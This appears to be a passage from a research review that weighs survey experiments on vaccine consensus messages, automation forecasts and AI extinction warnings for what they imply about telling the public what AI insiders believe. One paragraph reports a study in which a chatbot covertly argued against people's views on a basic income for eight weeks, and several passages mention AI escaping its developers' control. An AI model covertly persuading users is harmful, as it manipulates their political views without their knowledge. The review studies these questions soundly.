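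Two weeks after showing people the charts, Bartoš and colleagues asked them again what share of doctors trusted the vaccines and wanted to get vaccinated. Most of the misperception remained.

| | Doctors who trust the vaccines | Doctors who want to get vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own answers | 89% | 90% |
| Public's average guess beforehand | 61% | 57% |
| Gap | 28 points | 33 points |
| Effect of the charts after two weeks | 5 points | 6 points |
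| Share of the gap closed | 18% | 18% |

In the Czech study, a change of 5 or 6 points in people's beliefs about doctors' views accompanied a change of about 4 points in the share who got vaccinated. In the 2015 climate experiment, a 12.8-point gain in perceived consensus accompanied an estimated half-point gain in support for action. The units differ, because the Czech study counted vaccinated people and the climate experiment averaged positions on a scale, but the Czech ratio of behaviour change to belief change is still surprisingly high.

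The result looks even stranger if we suppose that the charts fully corrected 18% of readers and left the rest unchanged. In the control group, about 27 of every 100 people stayed unvaccinated. If the corrected readers were a random 18%, they would include only about 5 of those 27. To produce the measured effect, about four of those five would have had to get vaccinated because of three charts.

There are a few possible explanations. People may have forgotten the figure but kept the decision they made when they read it. Intentions to get vaccinated had already risen by about 3 points within two weeks. The charts may also have corrected hesitant people's beliefs more than other people's. Finally, the charts showed that 95% of doctors would recommend the vaccine to patients, which is advice as well as information about what doctors believe.

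Or the true effect may be smaller than 4 points. By chance, the group that saw the charts started slightly less vaccinated and with a slightly lower opinion of doctors' trust in the vaccines. The estimate is 3.5 points with the adjustments the researchers registered in advance, and 4.4 points with a set that also accounts for these differences. The published *p*-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.4 to 6.6 points and 1.3 to 7.5 points, respectively. An effect of one or two points would also fit the data, and would still be impressive for an intervention as cheap as showing people charts.

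### Tests in other countries

An American experiment had already suggested that medical consensus messages increase support for vaccines. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach (2015) showed 163 people a pie chart about childhood vaccines and compared them with 43 people who saw none. Perceived consensus was 90% among those who saw a chart and 84% among those who didn't. Support for vaccines was also 0.55 points higher on a seven-point scale. In standard deviations, that is several times the effect of the climate messages. The researchers concluded that perceived consensus acts as a "gateway" for vaccines as well.

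But the control group had only 43 people, so these numbers are very uncertain. Based on the published standard errors, the gain in support could be anywhere from almost nothing to a full point, and the drop in concern about vaccine risks could be due to chance, although the paper reports it as significant. Also, about two-thirds of the message group read that 90% of medical scientists think all parents should be *required* to vaccinate their children, which is a policy recommendation. The researchers merged the versions of the message, so their results don't show whether people responded to what scientists believe or to the policy they recommend.

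The results from Europe are mixed. CRESA's *Countering vaccine hesitancy through medical expert endorsement* (2022) describes an Italian study that followed 2,277 people through the vaccination campaign and sent them corrections of common worries from either medical researchers or ordinary people. The researchers' corrections raised intentions to get vaccinated more than those from ordinary people. Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2023), in *Medical Expert Endorsement Fails to Reduce Vaccine Hesitancy in U.K. Residents*, then tested the expert messages on British participants in six rounds, ten days apart. Among the 812 people offered a vaccine during the study, 61.7% of the message group and 59.6% of the control group got one.

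The researchers count this as a failure, and they calculated that the data were about ten times as likely if the messages had no effect as if they had one. But if the 812 people were split about evenly, the 95% confidence interval for that 2.1-point difference runs from about −5 to 9 points, and the Czech result falls well within it. The British messages were also vaguer, describing agreement among "the majority of experts", which could mean 51%. Someone who already assumed that most doctors favoured vaccination would have learned nothing about doctors' views from them.

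The null results of two Polish experiments, reported in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, are harder to explain away. People who thought that more scientists considered the vaccines safe were much more supportive of vaccination and of rules such as requiring a vaccination certificate at cultural events. Telling people that 97% of medical scientists consider the vaccines safe raised perceived consensus by 9 or 10 points, and about 6 points of that remained a week later. This shift is at least as large as the Czech correction. Yet support for the rules barely changed in either experiment, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Intentions to get vaccinated, measured in the second experiment, did not rise detectably either.

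The Polish researchers suspect that their message came too late. By their first experiment, in December 2021, vaccines had been available for months to anyone in Poland who wanted one, and those still unvaccinated had presumably made up their minds. The Czech participants saw their charts before most of them had to decide. It may also matter that the Czech charts showed the views of practising doctors, whom people meet, while the Polish message was about medical scientists.

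*COVID-19 vaccine skeptics are persuaded by pro-vaccine expert consensus messaging* (Białek, Meyers and colleagues, 2023) reaches a more optimistic conclusion from weaker evidence. The researchers showed unvaccinated people in several countries invented figures on expert opinion and asked for their views before and after. In the first experiment, the figures described a unanimous panel of health experts, and attitudes improved by 0.03 points on a five-point scale. In a second experiment, the most sceptical participants became 0.20 points more willing to get vaccinated, while the most willing became 0.11 points less so, a drop that was not statistically significant. Some of that would happen without any message, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. The study had no group that saw no expert figures, so it could not show how much of the change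 the message caused.

In *Expert Consensus Messaging as a Lever Against Vaccination Misinformation*, Kause and Schmid (2025) invented a disease and a vaccine for it so that participants would not already have settled opinions. Among 1,020 Germans, a consensus message did not make misinformation about the vaccine less convincing or raise intentions to take it. Kause and Schmid had planned the study to detect effects of about 0.35 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect like the one found in climate research.

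### When people accept a correction and still refuse

People can accept a correction without changing their behaviour as intended. In *Effective messages in vaccine promotion*, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014) tested several messages about the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine on a representative sample of 1,759 American parents. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the messages weakened the false belief that the vaccine causes autism but made parents less willing to vaccinate, especially those who already disliked vaccines. Frightening material did no better, and a story about a baby with measles increased worry about the vaccine's side effects.

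Nyhan and Reifler (2015), in *Does Correcting Myths about the Flu Vaccine Work?*, found something similar when they corrected the belief, held by 43% of Americans, that a flu vaccine can give you flu. The correction reduced both that belief and concern about the vaccine's safety, but it made people who were very worried about side effects less likely to say they would get vaccinated. It had no significant effect on the intentions of less worried people, according to a university summary, Dartmouth's *Study* (2014). Telling people how dangerous flu is did not change their intentions.

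One explanation for the drops in intention is that people who lose one reason for refusing look for others. However, *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents* tested the autism correction on parents again and found no effect on intentions in either direction. The drops therefore deserve little weight, and the safer conclusion is that correcting a belief often changes nothing else.

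These studies also corrected a false belief about vaccines, whereas the Czech researchers corrected what people thought about doctors. A parent can stop believing that vaccines cause autism and still suspect that doctors have private doubts. Learning that nine in ten doctors take the vaccine themselves addresses that suspicion directly. Telling the public what AI insiders believe would, like the Czech study, correct beliefs about what experts think.

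### How insider AI forecasts compare

Bartoš and colleagues expect messages like theirs to work best where people trust doctors and badly underestimate doctors' support for the vaccine. The Czech trial also had the advantage that doctors were almost unanimous and each participant could act on what they learned. No one has varied these four conditions separately. The Polish researchers worked under most of them and still found no effect.

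To measure how far the public misjudges what AI insiders believe, researchers would need to survey both the experts and the public, as the Czech team did. The expert survey would be harder, because AI researchers have no compulsory professional body with a list of members, and their employers might not want the results published.

**A trusted source with no evident stake.** Czech doctors gained little from recommending the vaccine and were taking it themselves. AI company employees earn their living from the technology they warn about, and many who say that AI could kill everyone go on building it. It isn't clear how much it matters that their conduct fits their words less well than the doctors' did. In the experiments by Białek and colleagues, hearing that experts had taken the vaccine or meant to was no more persuasive than hearing that they thought it safe.

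AI insiders are nowhere near 90% agreement, but a warning may need less agreement than a reassurance does. LISAvienna, a life-sciences network in Vienna, describes an experiment that compared two versions of a statement by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The older one said clearly that vaccines are not linked to autism, and the newer one stressed uncertainty. People who read the newer version worried more about safety and were less willing to get vaccinated. If official uncertainty can put people off a vaccine, then news that a sizeable minority of AI researchers fear a catastrophe might be enough to worry them about AI.

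**The comparison is weakest in what each person can do alone.** A Czech adult who changed their mind could book a vaccination as soon as they were eligible and would then have some protection, whatever anyone else did. People who want an AI safety law can answer a poll, write to a politician or vote for a candidate whom they may dislike for other reasons, but they get the law only if enough others do the same and a legislature then acts. This would be true even if a message gave every reader a perfectly accurate picture of what insiders think. Vaccinating four more people in every hundred gives those four some protection, whereas persuading four more to support independent safety standards for AI companies protects nobody by itself.

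Bauer is more hopeful about collective problems. In a press release from CERGE-EI (2022), his institute in Prague, he argues that people probably also underestimate expert agreement on issues such as climate change, and that this may weaken the public support needed to solve them. The climate experiments support his hope only slightly, and the Polish results on vaccination rules do not support it.

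An experiment by Kerr and van der Linden, which the Polish researchers cite, is a better precedent for insider warnings. It warned participants of a danger, telling them that scientists agree COVID-19 is a serious disease, and this increased their support for rules that bind everyone, such as mask mandates, quarantine for travellers and bans on gatherings. But people had seen governments impose such measures during the pandemic and could easily picture how they would reduce infections. Most people have never seen an AI safety law in operation and would find it much harder to tell whether one would prevent what the insiders fear.

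## Experiments that told people when AI would arrive

Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested whether short AI timelines alarm people more than long ones. They gave Americans different years for the arrival of AI that could take over a wide range of jobs. As a group, people who read a forecast became somewhat more worried about job losses, but an early date did not worry them more than a late one. The forecasts also did not change which policies they supported.

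This should discourage campaigners who hope that short timelines will win support on their own. But the experiment had too few participants to detect an effect as small as the climate message's, and telling people about automation in other ways has sometimes changed their policy views.

### Forecasts of 2026, 2030 and 2060

Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, surveyed 2,440 American adults and randomly divided them into four groups. Three groups read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060, with a different year for each group. The control group read no date.

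*People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a press release from Menon's university, UC Merced, describes the survey, which ran in March 2024. In each text, experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and rated their confidence in those estimates and their worry about job loss. They also gave their views on policies including a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), limits on automation, funding for job retraining and more funding for AI research.

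The texts barely changed when people expected automation to happen, even among those who had just read that experts predicted job-replacing AI within two years. Readers gave somewhat earlier dates than the control group, but according to UC Merced the difference was not meaningful.

Worry changed a little more. Menon and Zhang found that the three groups of readers, taken together, were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group. According to the press release, shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about their jobs, but Menon and Zhang write in the paper's abstract that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern. The abstract fits their oddest result, that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss when taken alone.

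Telling people the dates did not, however, significantly change their support for a basic income, retraining or limits on automation, whether Menon and Zhang analyzed the dates separately or together.

Menon and Zhang suspect that the 2060 forecast worried people because it was easier to believe than the 2026 one. This is plausible because 2060 falls between AI researchers' 2023 forecasts for machines outperforming humans at every task (2047) and for full automation of every occupation (2116), while 2026 is far earlier than either. Readers who doubted the 2026 forecast were also right, since human teachers and nurses are still working in December 2026. But the experiment did not test how credible people found the forecasts, so the explanation remains a guess.

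The difference between the 2060 text and the others may also be due to chance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the 2060 text had raised worry by 0.13 standard deviations and the 2026 text by 0.09. With groups of this size, the first result would be statistically significant and the second would not, yet the difference of 0.04 between them could easily be due to chance. Comparing three texts with one control group also makes a false positive more likely. If no text had any effect, at least one of the three would still look significant about one time in eight. The evidence that distant forecasts worry people most is therefore weaker than the evidence, from the combined rise in concern, that forecasts worry people at all.

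### Why a nearer date was supposed to matter

Menon and Zhang drew on *construal level theory*, a psychological theory that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones in concrete detail. By this logic, people told that AI will arrive in 2060 should think about the future of work in general, while people told 2026 should think about whether they can pay next year's rent. The nearer forecast should feel more real, so people should worry more and want the government to act.

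Some evidence suggests that making the future feel closer can change policy views. PoliSciData, a website for students of political analysis, summarises an experiment on people who speak both Estonian and Russian. Russian grammar marks the future tense and Estonian does not, so the researchers expected the future to feel closer to people thinking in Estonian. Support for policies with future benefits was greater in Estonian than in Russian, but the language made no difference when a policy had no obvious timeframe.

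The bilingual experiment changed how near the future felt without changing any facts. Menon and Zhang changed the forecast itself, which affects more than how near AI seems. An earlier date is more vivid, but it is also harder to believe and leaves less time for policy to work. A retraining programme that takes several years to set up is a sensible response to a forecast of 2060 but a poor one to a forecast of 2026. These effects could have cancelled out, so the theory may be right about vividness even though earlier dates had no visible effect. Menon and Zhang do not claim to have settled this, and they list the credibility of expert forecasts among the things their design did not test.

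They claim that their results fit a larger body of research in which making people feel closer to a risk does not necessarily increase their support for policies against it. This seems fair, as long as it isn't taken to mean that feeling closer to a risk never increases support.

### What the experiment could have missed

A *null result* is a failure to find a statistically significant effect. How much it tells us depends on the experiment's *power*, the probability that it would have detected an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a simple comparison of two groups with *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the smallest effect that reaches this standard, in standard deviations, is

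(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

The square root is the standard error of the difference. An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the usual 5% level. For 80% of estimates to be significant, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 + 0.84).

If Menon and Zhang divided their 2,440 participants evenly, each group had 610 people. For one forecast against the control group, the smallest detectable effect is then

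2.80 × √(2/610) ≈ 0.16 standard deviations

and for all 1,830 readers against the control group it is

2.80 × √(1/1,830 + 1/610) ≈ 0.13 standard deviations.

On a yes-or-no question with opinion evenly split, these equal about 8 and 6.5 percentage points. The first figure is consistent with a rule of thumb that *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) takes from a review of such experiments. The rule is that detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations with 80% power takes at least 700 people per group. Adjusting for participants' age, education and similar characteristics could improve the precision somewhat.

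The table shows how often a comparison between one forecast and the control group would detect effects of various sizes.

| True effect on support | In percentage points, if opinion is evenly split | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 standard deviations | 2.5 | 14% |
| 0.10 | 5 | 41% |
| 0.16 | 8 | 80% |
| 0.20 | 10 | 94% |

The effect in the first row is about as large as the effect of the "97% of climate scientists" message on Americans' support for climate action. If AI forecasts worked as well as that message, an experiment of this size would have about a 14% chance of detecting the effect. Combining the three groups of readers would raise that chance to only 19%.

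The rise in worry doesn't make the policy result more surprising, either. If reading a forecast raised worry by 0.15 standard deviations, and worry increased support as strongly as it appeared to in the American climate replication (a coefficient of 0.20), support would rise by 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 17,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that.

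Menon and Zhang say that "Americans' beliefs about automation risks are stubborn", but their study is stronger evidence against large changes than small ones. If a forecast had moved ten people in every hundred towards a policy, the study would almost certainly have detected it. It probably would have missed a shift of two or three, which would be a respectable result for a paragraph that takes a minute to read.

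### Other experiments on automation

Zhang had already run three experiments on automation, which she published in 2022 as *No Rage Against the Machines*. At the time, many people blamed immigration and trade for job losses caused more by technology. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that learning about the threat from automation did not change people's minds about immigration and trade in any of the three experiments. In a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, *no rage against machines* (2019), Zhang adds that awareness of automation did not raise support for policies to prepare workers for it.

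*The Impact of Fear of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, 2023) reports that workers in that research updated their beliefs about automation, but it describes the research's evidence on policy preferences as inconclusive. "Inconclusive" is more cautious than the subtitle of Zhang's paper, "Threat of Automation Does Not Change Policy Preferences".

Arntz and colleagues tested a reassuring message instead. In February and March 2019, they surveyed 5,147 people aged 18 to 55 in the United States and Germany, all employed or looking for work. More than half expected digital technology to increase unemployment. A randomly chosen group read that it need not, along with evidence from a study of robots that found no change in total hours worked. Concern about rising unemployment fell by about 0.15 standard deviations in this group. But on average, their answers to 15 policy questions did not change, nor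 did the share of a possible $1,000 lottery prize that they chose to give to charity.

This average combined shifts in opposite directions. People who already thought that technology would make human work more valuable wanted less government intervention after reading the reassuring text. Pessimists became less afraid of unemployment but did not change their policy views. People with neutral expectations wanted somewhat more intervention, though one would expect good news to have the opposite effect. Arntz and colleagues speculate that people ask politicians to address a problem only if it seems manageable, so reassuring them can increase their demand for policy. If they are right, an alarming forecast could reduce that demand among some of the people it frightens.

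Golin and Rauh's experiment did change average policy views, at least among people who got a shock. In March and April 2022, they asked 4,284 American workers how likely they were to lose their job to automation within ten years. The average answer was about 35%. Half of the participants then saw the estimate that other workers in their occupation had given in an earlier survey. Golin and Rauh put this figure beside the participant's own estimate and used red or green to mark it as bad or good news, according to a previous version of the paper (Golin and Rauh 2022).

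The worse the news was compared with what people had expected, the more redistribution they wanted. In standard deviations, and with probabilities written as fractions, Golin and Rauh's estimates amount to

effect on support for redistribution ≈ 0.06 + 0.22 × (figure shown − own estimate)

A worker who had guessed 10% and then saw 40% would move by 0.06 + 0.22 × 0.30 ≈ 0.13. Workers who saw a figure at least 50 points above their guess moved by 0.34, wanted an average income tax rate 4 points higher, and were 9 points more likely to say they would join a union. Good news had no clear effect on support for redistribution. It also did not clearly matter whether Golin and Rauh attributed the figures to Oxford economists or to "people like you".

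But few workers had a shock that large. The average gap between the figure shown and the worker's own estimate was only 2.4 points, because workers had guessed about right on average and good news largely offset bad. With that gap, the formula gives an average effect of about 0.065 standard deviations, barely more than the climate message's effect on support. Menon and Zhang had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect of that size, so the two studies' results are compatible even though their abstracts seem to conflict.

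The 0.34 also calls for caution because, although Golin and Rauh randomised who saw a figure, the size of the shock depended on what each person already believed. The workers who got very bad news had hardly been worried before, and such people may react to information differently from everyone else.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested a politician's statement rather than a statistic. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read a statement by a fictitious politician who warned that automation and AI would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and who promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one or none. Participants had to correctly answer questions about the statement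 before continuing, so they gave it far more attention than most people give to a politician.

In the group that read no statement, 64% thought politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The 6.7-point rise is about 0.14 standard deviations. Menon and Zhang would have had roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

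All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. Raising the subject seems to have had this effect, whatever the politician said about it. The exception was a tax on robots, which readers of the pessimistic statement favoured significantly more than readers of the optimistic one did.

Battiston and colleagues also asked people whether they would sign a real petition on Change.org. About 43% said they would, but only around 3% of the sample did. The pessimistic statement did not significantly change willingness to sign, even though it had raised demand for intervention. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found that the groups no longer differed on policy. By then, people had heard a good deal of other political news, including a presidential election and the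 fall of the German government.

| Experiment | What people learned | Change in policy views |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, three studies | Automation threatens jobs | None detected |
| Arntz and colleagues, 2019 | Automation has not reduced total employment | None on average; opposite movements by prior belief |
| Golin and Rauh, 2022 | The risk to their own occupation, as other workers see it | More support for redistribution after bad news |
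| Menon and Zhang, 2024 | Experts expect job-replacing AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060 | None detected |
| Battiston and colleagues, 2024 | A politician expects job losses and promises protection | 6.7 points more demand for intervention, gone two months later |

### Why only some of them changed policy views

Golin and Rauh think the difference depends on whose job is at risk. They cite an experiment by Ladreit (2022) in which information about the whole economy did not change policy preferences, because it changed people's view of the total risk but not of the risk to their own occupation. Menon and Zhang's texts were similarly general, so a nurse could accept that experts expect AI to replace many workers and still assume that patients will want a human nurse.

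This explanation can't be complete, because the pessimistic statement in Battiston and colleagues' experiment was also general, and it raised demand for intervention without making people think their own jobs were in more danger. Perhaps people will ask politicians to "intervene" out of concern for others, but want higher taxes and payments only when they expect to need the money. That would reconcile the two results, though nobody has tested both kinds of message on the same policy questions.

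How much people learn also matters. Arntz and colleagues told another group that automation shifts jobs from unskilled to skilled workers. This had little effect, presumably because around 90% of people already expected automation to affect workers unequally. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, everyone in a group saw the same year regardless of what they already believed. For someone who expected AI to take most jobs by 2035, a forecast of 2030 is mildly bad news and one of 2060 is a relief. Averaging over people with different expectations could hide real reactions, as it did in Golin and Rauh's data. However, the 2060 forecast was the one that raised worry, which does not fit this explanation well.

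The best explanation may be that a forecast isn't an argument for a policy. The politician in Battiston and colleagues' experiment told people that AI would eliminate jobs and that the government should protect workers. Menon and Zhang's participants read only a prediction and had to work out whether a basic income was a good response. Even AI researchers disagree about what follows from such predictions. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey published shortly before Menon and Zhang's fieldwork, more than half of the researchers thought that worsened inequality and five other AI scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern, but they disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

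Direct argument can change people's opinions on a basic income. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot argued against people's views on the policy. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by the equivalent of 21 percentage points, measured immediately afterwards. Eight weeks of covert persuasion, in which the chatbot raised its arguments whenever the topic came up, moved it by 1 point. A timeline in a news story is probably more like the covert version, because it gives readers a fact that bears on the policy but doesn't argue for it.

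### How far this applies to AI insiders

Menon and Zhang attributed their forecasts to experts, whom readers could have imagined as university professors. Readers may see an insider's forecast as better informed or as more self-interested. It can also be more specific. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* discusses Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. A young accountant can relate that forecast to their own job much more easily than one about "transformative AI". None of these experiments tested Amodei's forecast.

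The fieldwork, from March 2024, is also old by the standards of AI. People were judging a forecast for 2026 by the chatbots of the time. Advances in 2025 and 2026 may have made short timelines easier to believe, and have probably made some of them less newsworthy. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public and experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The median answer was 3 hours among the public and 3.4 among experts. The two groups differed much more on eight-hour tasks. Much of what a forecast could now teach people is therefore how soon further advances will come.

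The choice of policies is a bigger obstacle to applying these results to AI safety. A basic income and retraining compensate people for lost jobs. They would do nothing to stop an AI system from escaping its developers' control, and someone who fears that could reasonably oppose both and still want mandatory safety tests. Even people worried about work may want slower change more than compensation. Kuo and co-authors (2021) found that workers worried about technological displacement prefer policies that slow technology down. The closest policy Menon and Zhang asked about was limiting automation, and support for it did not detectably change. But limiting the use of machines at work differs from regulating the companies that build the most capable models.

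Another experiment suggests that whether a study finds an effect can depend on which policies it asks about. Battiston and colleagues describe a study by Anelli and co-authors (2025) that showed workers videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for restrictive policies, including AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not support for traditional redistribution.

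## Experiments that warned people about AI catastrophe

The automation experiments tested how people respond to the prospect of losing work, but some AI insiders warn that AI could kill everyone. That warning might change people's views even if a predicted date does not. Several researchers have tested such warnings since 2024. Reading one makes people rate an AI catastrophe as more possible, at least for a few minutes. The evidence that it increases their support for regulation is much weaker, mainly because few of these researchers measured policy support well.

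### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest tests, three experiments run with 10,800 people in the first half of 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. All were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

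Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five news headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read five about harms that AI causes already, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone or political slant. The researchers did not vary who gave the warning.

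Participants then rated how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various outcomes. On a five-point scale, the extinction headlines raised ratings of existential risks by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Some participants in the third experiment used a ten-point scale instead. Their ratings rose by 0.31 points, a smaller fraction of the scale, and the increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The correction was needed because they had preregistered 69 hypotheses, three or four of which would have looked significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

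Assuming answers on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of about 1.2, a fairly typical figure, the headlines moved ratings by a little over 0.2 standard deviations. The "97% of climate scientists" message moved beliefs about the climate by only 0.06 to 0.12 standard deviations. This fits the idea that stating a danger outright has more effect than leaving people to work it out.

However, "will cause or be capable of causing" mixes two questions, since someone can accept that AI could cause a catastrophe and still not expect one. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after their first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. All the increases reported above come from the original question.

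In the separate questions, participants thought existential risks less likely than present harms, but rated the impact of the two about equally if they happened. This is strange because, read literally, a threat to humanity's existence should score far higher than biased software. People may have given high ratings to anything that sounded bad, or may not have pictured extinction when they answered. In either case, ratings of "existential risk" measure what people fear rather loosely.

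### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics argue that talk of human extinction draws attention away from damage AI is already doing, such as reproducing social biases or spreading misinformation, and that this suits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test this argument, which they call the "distraction hypothesis".

The experiments showed no consistent sign that warnings about AI catastrophe reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read the extinction headlines rated AI's capacity to cause present harms slightly higher (by 0.18 points on a five-point scale). The second experiment is the best evidence for the critics, because the rated impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale and narrowly missed significance after correction. But the rated likelihood of those harms rose by 0.36 in the same experiment,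 and neither rating changed significantly in the third, larger experiment.

The third experiment also rules out a large distraction effect. The published *p*-values imply 95% confidence intervals of about −0.2 to 0.4 points for impact and −0.2 to 0.3 for likelihood, so the headlines probably reduced concern about present harms by no more than a fifth of a point out of ten, if at all.

The experiments show that an ordinary reader can take in a warning about extinction without dismissing the harm from deepfakes. In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi concluded that "the public discourse shouldn't be 'either-or.'" But some critics fear that such warnings divert resources rather than public worry, and the experiments don't test that. Participants could give every risk a high rating, whereas legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited space.

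### Jobs and children against extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigners should talk about jobs and children first, because years of prominent extinction warnings have not produced a mass movement.

In October 2025, researchers tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to learn which would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

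Messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children came second, and their scores varied least, so the theme seemed to work however the researchers worded it. Weapons of mass destruction got a middling score, and existential risk came last overall. In the detailed results, existential risk came last or second-to-last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract puts it last "across all demographics".

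This method is called *maximum difference scaling*, or MaxDiff. In its simplest form, the score for a message is

(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

Each question adds one "most" and one "least", so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores must average zero. Whether a message scores above or below zero therefore shows only how it compares with the others, not whether it would move anybody.

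Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group and did not measure participants' views before and after, so their test can't distinguish a message that changes minds from one that repeats what people already think. People who already worry about their jobs may find a message about jobs compelling because they agree with it, and finish the survey with their opinions unchanged. An extinction message could therefore be more persuasive than a jobs message even if participants ranked it lower. Even an accurate ranking could hide how close the two are. If a jobs message would persuade 25 out of 100 readers to sign a petition and an extinction message would persuade 20, participants who judged this correctly would put extinction last, although it works nearly as well.

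Participants were also predicting their own behaviour, which people do badly, as Battiston and colleagues' petition showed. In Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs, the winning theme, may therefore be a poor one for getting people to demand a law.

The ranking still deserves some weight as a guide to which messages will hold attention. The researchers work for campaigning and policy organisations and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them, so they had no obvious wish for the extinction message to do badly. That message also ranked at or near the bottom in most demographic groups, so its poor result doesn't come from one unusual set of people.

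Their explanation for the result is more speculative. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage most easily with things that relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this applies to AI. They also point to Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through several well-publicised extinction warnings and rose in August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. That comparison is suggestive, but it is hard to generalise from a single news story about one death.

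The middling score for weapons of mass destruction may matter more for insider forecasts than extinction's last place. A weapon built with AI could also kill an enormous number of people, but readers know what a weapon is and who might use it. Amodei's worry about AI agents taking over the internet with a botnet is closer to a warning about weapons than to a bare probability of doom, but nobody has yet tested whether it would score higher than a probability alone.

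There is also disagreement about what campaigners would gain by talking about jobs and children. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about present harms will lead to rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They cite environmental policy, in which separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into one agenda. But they accept that politicians might stop at parental controls and age limits for chatbots. Those measures could satisfy worried parents without doing anything about an AI system that escapes its developers' control.

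### A book event at Harvard

People who hear a full argument might respond differently from people who see a sentence or a headline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is a survey of the audience at a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and runs the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

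In surveys before and after, the audience estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that nobody outside the AI companies did much to stop them. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys, and their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

Much of the 20-point rise in the median comes from how the researchers recorded the answers. People chose among seven ranges, and the figures of 50% and 70% are the midpoints of "40–60%" and "60–80%", so the median jumps 20 points when the middle respondent moves up one range. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times, while 29 people moved up and 6 moved down.

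| How much people said they already knew | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The table shows the pattern one would expect if the talk taught newcomers something. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and people who have just heard a surprising argument may be more likely to say they knew little beforehand. The "expert" row is based on two people.

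Kestin and Soares calculated that these changes were 3,734 times as likely if people tended to move up as if they were equally likely to move either way. This all but rules out chance, but without a control group, the study can't show that the arguments caused the shift. People sometimes change their answers just because a researcher asks twice, and after an hour with a speaker, they know which answers he would like to hear. In the American climate replication, without the control group that sorted words, the researchers would have estimated the consensus message's effect on worry at nearly three times its real size.

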